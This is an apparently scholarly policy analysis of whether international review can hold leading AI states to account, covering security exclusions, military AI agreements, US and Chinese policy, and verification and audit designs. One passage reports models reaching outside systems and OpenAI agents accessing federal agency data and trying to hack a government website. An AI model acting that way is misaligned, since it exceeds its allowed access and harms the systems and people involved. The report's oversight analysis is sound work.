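Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The next day's list, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one of the companies, Sakana AI.

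The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the "non-sensitive" findings and share warnings of serious incidents. The Call does not mention military or national security uses, and it does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive. A government could therefore withhold the findings of its defence tests without invoking any exclusion.

The published versions also differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. None of the three sets up a body to verify anything. On information sharing, the signatories only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

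The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the Paris meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The Call places no explicit limits on military AI, so such limits cannot explain why the United States and China did not sign.

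### One model, two customers

Suppose an American company sells a general-purpose model to the public across the EU, and a member state's defence ministry also buys access. The company has duties because it put the model on the EU market, and they apply wherever it is based, as INNOQ's *Article 2* shows. It must document the model and, if the model is among the most capable, test it for serious risks and report serious incidents. The ministry's purchase does not cancel these duties, because the military exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, and does not mention the general-purpose models inside them.

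The rules for the ministry depend on what it does with the model.

| Use of the model | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| The public buys it as a chatbot | Applies | Applies |
| The ministry plans air strikes with the same chatbot | Does not apply | Does not apply (defence) |
| A contractor builds a targeting tool on it, for the ministry only | Does not apply to the tool | Does not apply (defence) |
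| An intelligence agency sifts citizens' messages with it | Does not apply | The state may opt out, but must respect human rights law |
| The ministry screens applicants for civilian office jobs with it | Applies | Probably applies |
| Police borrow the targeting tool to watch crowds | Applies | Applies, unless the state treats the crowds as a national security matter |

The obligations therefore apply to the public model but not to the ministry, except when the ministry uses the model for civilian work. The hardest case is a separate model that the company trains only for the ministry. The military exclusion does not mention models, but a government would probably argue that the clause protecting its national security powers covers such a model.

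The company's voluntary promises have the same gap. Under the Seoul commitments, it should test the model before releasing it, and outsiders may see a summary of the results. But the ministry may use a version without the public model's safeguards, so the published tests might be a poor guide to how that version behaves. The ministry has made no promises of its own. If the model fails during a military operation, the Paris Call encourages but does not require governments to share news of serious AI control incidents.

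### Agreements on military AI

Governments have also negotiated texts about military AI itself. These texts do not need a security exclusion because military use is their subject. They are therefore a better test of whether states will accept review of their military use of AI.

The longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. A group of government experts that decides by consensus has discussed them since 2017 under a conventional weapons treaty with 128 parties.

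Even there, some governments have tried to narrow the subject through definitions, which can have much the same effect as a security exclusion. In 2025 China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the text to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, the term in the group's mandate. Most other states wanted to delete the word, according to Bruun and colleagues, because it could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage property. India, Japan and Singapore preferred a definition limited to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, but others thought this could make the group's work too narrow.

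That September, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument. In November 2026 seven countries, led by neither Washington nor Beijing, proposed starting those negotiations. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Most states want to go further than the consensus rule allows. A UN resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 163 states the same autumn, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

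The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on the subject. The early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised text that November dropped this. States that endorse the declaration promise to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out, and each state decides what is appropriate.

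| Text | States in support | United States | China | Reporting or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Led it | Did not endorse | Each state publishes what it thinks appropriate |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | None |
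| General Assembly resolution 80/58, 2025 | 167 | Voted against | Did not oppose | One exchange of views and a UN summary |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Voluntary sharing of information |

The REAIM totals for 2023 and 2024 come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that China was not among the earlier endorsers, but the "blueprint" it describes is the 2024 text.

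Only 35 of the 85 states at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed the declaration that day. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, and Britain and France are the only great powers among them. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that delegates told Reuters tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. That tension may therefore explain the low total as much as the declaration's contents do.

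The Pathways text, published by REAIM (2026), comes closer to peer review than its predecessors. Under it, states should consider telling each other how they oversee military AI and assess its risks, "where consistent with national security". They could also explore visits to each other's facilities, if feasible and consistent with national security. The text also mentions legal reviews, audit trails and incident reporting, but each state would carry these out itself, and no other state or body would check the results.

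RSIS found that the summit left out three of an expert commission's five core recommendations, including a permanent forum for dialogue and a binding agreement to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. RSIS was not surprised by the nuclear omission. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including Pakistan and North Korea, so resistance was not confined to the great powers.

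The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. The resolution asked for little. According to UNODA, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva and have UN officials write a factual summary of them.

The United States did not attend the UN exchanges on military AI held over three days in June 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants considered options from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the meetings could grow into a permanent forum, but the great powers' reluctance to develop shared norms is an obstacle.

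None of these texts requires a state to report on its military AI, answer other states' questions about it or receive recommendations.

### The argument over exclusions

Governments defend security exclusions partly on legal grounds. The EU and the Council of Europe can act only within the powers their members gave them. This explains the exclusions in the AI Act and the convention, but not the General Assembly's, because the UN regularly deals with weapons and war. The Assembly's members chose to discuss civilian AI separately.

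Secrecy is a stronger reason for these exclusions. To judge a targeting system, inspectors might need its data, its test results and the orders that govern its use, so the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections can reveal too much, could be severe. This is an argument against detailed inspection, but it does not explain why governments also avoid describing their general policies.

Exclusions may also persuade more states to sign. The United States, though not a member of the Council of Europe, helped draft its AI convention and signed it in September 2024. That year it also sponsored the Assembly's resolution on civilian AI. It opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI, but by then it had a new president who was generally more hostile to UN initiatives, so the comparison does not show how much the exclusions mattered.

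Critics of the exclusions object mainly that governments can stretch them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption" whose unclear limits undermine legal certainty. It argues that the risk is greater because private companies develop and run so much AI. The convention's official commentary confirms that the exemption applies to any type of entity, so a company working for a security service could benefit from it.

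In *Cop out*, the civil liberties group Statewatch criticises the AI Act's security exemptions from the perspective of people whom police and immigration authorities monitor. It warns that AI could give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity". The Act covers ordinary policing, but a government could try to exempt the same software by describing a protest or a border crossing as a national security matter.

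While governments were still drafting the convention, ECNL (2023) set out an alternative to excluding national security, based on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant lets a state restrict some rights for national security, but only if the restriction has a clear legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. The government then has to justify what it has done, which it would not have to do if the agreement excluded the activity, and a reviewer can reject the justification.

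Despite these exclusions, the Human Rights Committee could ask a government about AI surveillance under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as it asked the United States about secret prisons.

These texts give some support to the security claim, that governments of every kind resist review of their defences. France is the only great power in the EU, yet the EU's members agreed to exclude military and national security uses from an otherwise strict law. The evidence for the power claim comes from the military texts, because many smaller states have asked for rules on autonomous weapons that the United States and Russia oppose. But most of those smaller states have few such weapons to give up, and even the REAIM documents that middle powers wrote for themselves let each state decide what to disclose.

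## Does the record carry over to states leading in frontier AI?

Security exclusions in AI agreements do not stop other governments from criticising the United States or China over civilian models. How much either government would care depends partly on whether it treats frontier AI as strategic, and both have described it that way.

### How Washington treats frontier AI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in which the winner will set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. It recommends collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, publishing the results. Its diplomacy section includes stricter enforcement of export controls on computing power and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.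 At a summit in India in February 2026, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The US government examines American models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions before release, according to Giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to burden companies with regulation. The order gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and deciding which models the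 policy covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The law blog Alston Privacy notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to license models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

Outsiders can learn little about what the government finds in its reviews. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to the confidential process and asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for these reviews.

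On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that an order issued the same day required federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change existing legal definitions. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves.

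In December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that they would also "aim" to hold a board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observed that the auditors had no deadline to finish. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed these dates. The published commitments give other governments no role, so the accord is self-regulation under American supervision rather than peer review.

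### The cryptography findings

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet while each was testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

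American agencies had alerted the public three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that companies and officials had discussed the problem privately since the summer. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models under a review much stricter than the public knew.

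People worldwide rely on the same cryptography, but most foreign governments presumably could not ask about the weaknesses because they had not heard of them. In the inequality, q was close to zero. Secrecy also had a safety purpose, since publishing the methods would have helped attackers. Human rights reviewers seldom face this problem, because exposing torture in a prison does not help anyone else commit it.

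### How Beijing treats frontier AI

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for military-civil fusion, a policy of sharing technology between civilian organisations and the armed forces.

China has required companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The service must also uphold "core socialist values", so officials are checking for political content as well as danger. The rules do not cover models that a company never offers to the public. Chinese officials may know a great deal about some models without foreign reviewers learning any of it.

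China is friendlier than the United States to international AI institutions. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan supports the UN's work on AI and lists safety and respect for national sovereignty among its principles, but does not propose that governments review each other's conduct. China's record in the Human Rights Council suggests it would prefer general discussion to criticism of named countries.

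The two governments can agree on undemanding texts. In 2026 China and Russia joined the other G20 members in endorsing the Carolina Principles, a non-binding, American-backed framework that favours light regulation and discourages new regulatory agencies. Critics will find it hard to shame a government for breaking promises that require so little.

### What makes the leading AI states hard to influence

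Strategic competition raises C, the burden of complying. If a government expects AI to decide the balance of power, it may regard even a short delay for testing as a military loss, though a smaller one if its rival accepts the same delay. Human rights obligations seldom work this way, because a government that frees a political prisoner does not usually fall behind a rival that keeps its own prisoners locked up.

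Rivalry also weakens criticism. China can dismiss American tests of its models as propaganda, and the United States can treat Chinese complaints as an attempt to slow American AI development. Terman's work on shaming suggests that allies would be more persuasive, but many depend on American technology or protection.

The material loss, M, is probably small for both the United States and China. A country that wanted to punish the United States by refusing to use its most capable models would have few alternatives outside China. The two powers can hurt each other through American controls on advanced chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, but they have used these measures mainly in disputes over trade and military technology.

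### What gives other states some influence

Outsiders can test a released model without its home government's permission, much as spies could count interwar warships. They can go further if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then download and modify it. Unreleased models, which may be more dangerous, are not open to outside checks.

Companies also have more to lose abroad than their governments do. They need foreign customers, investors and researchers, and a regulator in a large market can impose conditions on them even if it has no influence over Washington or Beijing. The American plan also makes foreign adoption of American models, hardware and standards a goal of national policy, and a reputation for unsafe models would make that goal harder to reach.

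Accidents can also harm the developer's own country. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached outside systems. Nextgov reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) that OpenAI agents had accessed data at two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. The accord's timing suggests that these incidents influenced it more than foreign criticism did. This still helps reviewers, because a government that already wants fewer accidents has less reason to refuse advice on preventing them.

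Concern for standing, S, is harder to judge. Both governments want to shape world standards, and China presents safety as one of its principles. But the American plan is to make the country's AI the "gold standard" mainly by spreading its technology, so the US government may care more about being ahead than about being seen as careful.

Public worry could raise D, the political harm at home, more in the United States than in China. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and one in ten were more excited than concerned. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though Chinese respondents to such online surveys tend to be more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Worried citizens in China also have fewer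 ways to put pressure on their government.

The table applies the earlier inequality to three requests. The numbers are again invented.

| Request to a leading AI state | q | M | S | D | q × (M + S + D) | C | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have developers publish safety tests of released models | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Let foreign experts test an unreleased model | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | No |
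| Explain how the armed forces use a model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 10 | No |

The government agrees only to the first request, and by a small margin. If its rival refused the same request and the resulting disadvantage raised C from 3 to 5, the government would refuse too. It would also refuse if the public cared less and D fell from 2 to 0.5, because the expected loss would then be only 2.8. Even certain criticism would not make it agree to the other two requests.

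### Where the comparison with human rights is weak

Torture in a foreign prison seldom puts other countries' citizens at risk, but a dangerous AI model can harm people in any country with an internet connection. Governments therefore have a more direct reason to criticise unsafe AI, and to keep doing so when it is inconvenient. They also have more reason to impose penalties that hurt themselves too. Lebovic and Voeten argued that a government gains little by cutting its own aid to punish abuses abroad. A government that restricts an unsafe model, however, also protects its own people.

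Reciprocity could also work. One government might test its models more carefully in return for another doing the same, much as the United States and Russia traded inspections under New START. Like that treaty, the arrangement could collapse if either side stopped complying.

FATF is a closer precedent than the UPR in this respect, because criminal money crosses borders, as radiation does. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires its members to report on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants and have other members review the reports. All five great powers have joined, although the convention does not cover military reactors. Their membership shows that great powers will accept peer review of a dangerous technology, but not that the reviews have made their reactors safer.

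Governments with a direct interest may still not choose peer review. Some may prefer to spy on foreign AI projects or build their own. Others may say nothing because they want access to the best models.

### Three possible conclusions

Pessimists can point out that the United States has rejected global AI governance and boycotted its own human rights review, and that China fought hard to avoid even a debate on Xinjiang. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks AI dominance. If they are right, leading states will respond to threats that can stop a project, and recommendations will have little effect. The arms control record supports this view where military advantage is at stake. This view fits less well with FATF, whose failing grades contributed to new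 laws in both the United States and China without any such threat.

A more hopeful view is that peer pressure can improve safety practice even if it cannot influence military use. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues make a related argument in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), that the risks of cooperation depend on the subject and that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. The nuclear safety convention is a precedent for separating safety from military use, and the American concession on the torture convention shows that a great power may move when C is low. But the boundary is less stable in AI than in nuclear power. The cryptography findings came from routine tests of what new models could do, and soon became a matter for the NSA. A government that fears such results may classify the tests themselves.

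The remaining view is that foreign criticism works only through companies and domestic politics. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because they want access to the European market and find a single standard cheaper. Simmons's research on human rights treaties emphasises the courts and campaigners who use international commitments at home. In the United States, groups such as those behind the September letter could cite a foreign review to demand more openness, as prosecutors cited FATF's grades to argue for ownership reporting.

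The word "only" goes too far, because Koh's memo shows that difficulties with allies directly helped change the American position on torture. A new administration also exempted American companies from ownership reporting within months of taking office, which is good evidence that domestic support can disappear. In China, companies still need foreign customers, but they have much less freedom to resist their government, and campaigners have even less. Pressure through companies may therefore improve the models China exports without affecting those it keeps for its own use.

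## Designs that could keep review effective on leading AI states

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Under the framework described in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), governments would agree on safety measures, standards and testing methods, and set basic rules on openness. Independent evaluators would examine the most advanced models, and countries that cannot yet do these things would get help.

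In his reported remarks, Guterres did not specify who would do the overseeing, whether they would examine governments or only companies' models, or what would happen if a government refused. The next day he told the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), but he apparently did not say whether the framework would cover military models. The summit itself made a weaker request, calling on states only to "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the request.

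Governments also seem poorly prepared for verification and compliance, the hardest part. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares their readiness and lists both among the weaker areas.

### A test case

Suppose governments have agreed to tell each other about dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. A company in a leading AI state then trains a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. The state's armed forces use the model, and the company sells the public a version with safeguards. The government withholds its report on the grounds that the model serves its military.

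Other governments would want to know whether the capability exists, whether the safeguards on the public version work, whether criminals could steal the unprotected version, and what the armed forces plan to do with the capability. No plausible design would answer the last question, but several could help answer the first three.

### Making silence less useful

In the Universal Periodic Review, a state can avoid receiving recommendations by staying away. An AI review could go ahead without the absent state, using tests of released models, company documents and incident reports. The reviewers would publish their findings on schedule, along with the questions the government had declined to answer. The UN's Human Rights Committee already examines states that file no report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) similarly proposes that auditors should count a company's refusal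 to give access against it, unless the company has a good reason.

This design costs little money, but the reviewers lose the chance to have their mistakes corrected, and the government can dismiss the result as uninformed. It fails completely if outsiders do not know the model exists.

Security exclusions in AI agreements let governments drop a whole subject without explaining why. A narrower exclusion would protect only specific details, such as military targets or methods that would help attackers. The government would have to give a reason for each omission and publish an unclassified summary of the rest. Managed access in chemical weapons inspections works on a similar principle. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version of the report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

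Someone has to judge whether the reasons are genuine. A leading AI state would probably not show its secrets to a foreign judge, and other governments might not trust a domestic one. The summary could also be too vague to be useful.

### Making refusal more expensive

A great power can ignore bad reviews partly because they do it little harm. FATF has partly addressed this by giving countries grades that banks take seriously. An AI body could grade countries against technical standards, and its members could make it harder for badly graded countries to sell models, buy advanced chips or rent computing power.

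Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a system in which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield notes that many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, so a few governments could enforce the rule.

The pressure would be uneven, however. The United States helps control that supply chain and is unlikely to cut itself off. China might regard the scheme as American export controls under another name and put more effort into making its own chips. Restrictions on selling models would affect American companies more, but they would not cover a model that a company supplies only to its own country's army.

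Middle powers could set such conditions together. Each alone has too much to lose by offending Washington or Beijing, but companies would find it harder to give up all their markets than just one. At the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain market access. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that buyers' ability to cut off a model in an emergency "has to be a condition of the sale". Neither proposal is a detailed plan yet.

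The Ottawa Convention is an encouraging precedent because middle powers helped create a stigma against landmines that probably influenced the United States, even though it never joined. But AI models are far more useful to most countries than landmines. A coalition of middle powers could break up if a leading state offered some members better access to models or threatened them with tariffs.

### Working through companies

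Outside auditors can examine a company even when its government will not answer questions. Brundage and colleagues divide such audits into four levels by how much confidence they provide. Their estimates of what the audits would cost are very rough.

| Level of assurance | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
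| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately, and they expected the second within months. They thought the third and fourth might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

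Financial auditing is the obvious precedent, but it has a familiar weakness because the company usually pays the auditor. AI audits have another weakness, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". Auditors may approve a company's best-known product and miss a riskier system elsewhere, and a company may make a version with different safeguards for a single customer, such as a government agency. The American companies that have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December could therefore pass an audit that did not cover their military work.

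Audits and foreign reviews also need an audience with some power over the government. An agreement could require each government to present its review to the legislature and reply to it by a fixed date. Courts could treat an audit as evidence of whether a company had been careful, and investors could ask to see it. American prosecutors used FATF's grades similarly.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require audits of the AI that governments buy, with especially strong rules for defence. A defence ministry could follow that advice without giving foreigners access. But the American government could keep a military model out of court by invoking state secrets, as it did with much of the CIA's detention programme. Chinese courts and legislators have less freedom than American ones to challenge their government.

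### Checking without publishing everything

Governments may be more candid in private. In a confidential review, a small group would exchange reports, question each other's experts and publish little or nothing. European states already share unpublished military data under the Vienna Document. Belfield expected national AI safety institutes to share test results with their partners, at least confidentially. The British and American institutes had agreed to run at least one joint test, though only on a publicly accessible model.

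The public and most other countries would learn nothing from such a group, and a single leak could stop its members from speaking candidly. American experience at home suggests another drawback. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) described a reported 30-day federal review during which models stay in high-security environments. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models, and some people feared that customers would turn to "government-approved" competitors.

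A group of allies would also leave out China. Reciprocal inspection between the United States and China could address each side's fear that only its rival would benefit from openness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how inspectors could jointly watch a data centre's entrances to see which chips go in and out, as American and Soviet negotiators planned to do for missiles under the START treaty. Cameras inside would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips. Scher and Thiergart think entrance monitoring could be ready in under two years.

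Managed access could protect the most secret sites. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), these sites might rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that their highest level of audit may eventually be needed to verify cooperation between the two countries. But a model can be sent out of a building over a cable, and cameras pointed at the chips would not show it. The arrangement could also collapse once either side lost interest, as New START's inspections did.

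Remote technical checks would reduce the need to trust a government's own reports. One method tests where a chip is by measuring how quickly it answers a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

(300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds) / 2 = 1,500 km

away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends trying out such checks on export controls, which would show whether they could support a broader agreement later. It cautions that they only detect violations, so officials would still have to investigate and respond.

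These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips is the problem most likely to make them fail. Satellites can usually find a data centre with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. A centre a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. If a government actively tries to hide its data centres, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

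Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### What other governments would learn in the test case

| Design | What it would still deliver | What would probably stay hidden |
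|---|---|---|
| Review without the absent state | Tests of the public version; a published record of the refusal | The military version |
| Narrow exclusion with reasons | A summary of the danger and of how the company protects the model | Technical methods and military plans |
| Graded standards | A worse grade and a commercial reason to report | Everything, if the government accepts the losses |
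| Coalition of middle powers | Safety conditions and an emergency cut-off for the public version | The military version |
| Company audits | Evidence on public safeguards and perhaps on protection against theft | Military work that auditors cannot enter |
| Domestic hooks | Questions from legislators, insurers and investors | Anything the government keeps classified |
| Confidential group | A private warning, if the government trusts the group | Military plans; everything, for countries outside the group |
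| US–China inspection | Evidence about chips and site security, from both sides | What the model can do, unless inspectors may test it |
| Technical verification | The location and approximate scale of known computing | The model's abilities and purpose |

A private warning would help most because countries could then repair their power grids, but it may also be what the government least wants to give. If its armed forces hope to use the flaws against a rival, every repair makes the model less useful to them, and an ally that runs the same software might pass the warning on.

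Audits and a narrow exclusion would complement each other here. Auditors could report on the model's public version and the company's defences against theft, and the government could explain what it had excluded. Neither step would require the government to reveal its military plans. But the army's use of the model might still be dangerous, and other countries would have to trust the government's assurance that it was safe.

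### Trade-offs

A strict review may drive away the states that matter most. In an invented example, the United States accounts for 60% of the danger from frontier AI, China for 30% and everyone else for 10%. A strict review reduces the danger from each member by 40%, and a weak one reduces it by 5%.

| Who joins | Type of review | Reduction in total danger |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Weak | 5% |
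| Everyone except the United States and China | Strict | 4% |
| Everyone except the United States | Strict | 16% |
| Everyone | Strict | 40% |

On these numbers, the strict review is better if at least one of the two leaders joins, and the weak review is slightly better if neither does. The comparison would change if strict rules in smaller countries also affected American and Chinese companies that sell there.

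Publishing reviews gives campaigners and legislators material to use, but it also encourages officials to say as little as possible. Reviewers could publish grades and refusals while keeping technical details within a smaller group. They could also wait to describe a dangerous flaw until everyone has repaired it, when disclosure may be harmless. Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments might share near misses more readily if the first report went only to other experts.

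Market penalties invite retaliation, and the countries that impose them may lose access to the best models. A coalition could defend its penalties more easily if it applied the same rules to its own companies and began with modest conditions, such as an audit or an emergency cut-off. Companies might accept these to keep their customers, even if their governments objected. A ban on all models from a badly graded country would be much harder to sustain.

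### Binding verification or weak universal review?

Some people think governments should focus on a binding agreement with inspections. Criticism alone has seldom persuaded a great power to open its arsenal, and a government that expects military advantage from AI has strong reason to leave its most dangerous models out of a voluntary report. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings also suggest that waiting is risky, because as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the sites that inspectors need to find will become smaller and easier to hide. An agreement also has some public support. In October, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on the launch of Team Human, a movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

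The main reply is that the United States currently rejects global governance of AI, and work on inspection methods alone will not change that. Belfield, who favours strong institutions, thinks they may take years or decades to build. Inspectors can also count chips more easily than they can establish what a secret model does. Still, research on verification does not have to wait for a treaty, and without that research governments might be unable to act if they later wanted one.

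Others think a weak review of every country is worth having now. NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes using the UN's AI meetings to develop a common testing framework, with basic transparency requirements and thresholds for disclosure. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first meeting, in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A regular review would give them a chance to question the states whose models they use. It could also build a record for later bargaining, as the Helsinki meetings did for years before Soviet leaders wanted something in return.

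Critics can answer that a weak review may do harm by making governments look more accountable than they are. A leading AI state could collect praise from friendly states, accept recommendations to "continue" its good work and leave its military models out of the review. Reviewers could limit this by asking specific questions and publishing any the government did not answer.

Supporters of weak review also hope it will grow stronger. The International Atomic Energy Agency's first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but its inspectors now have much wider powers. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging example, because it still has no inspectors after almost four decades of declarations.
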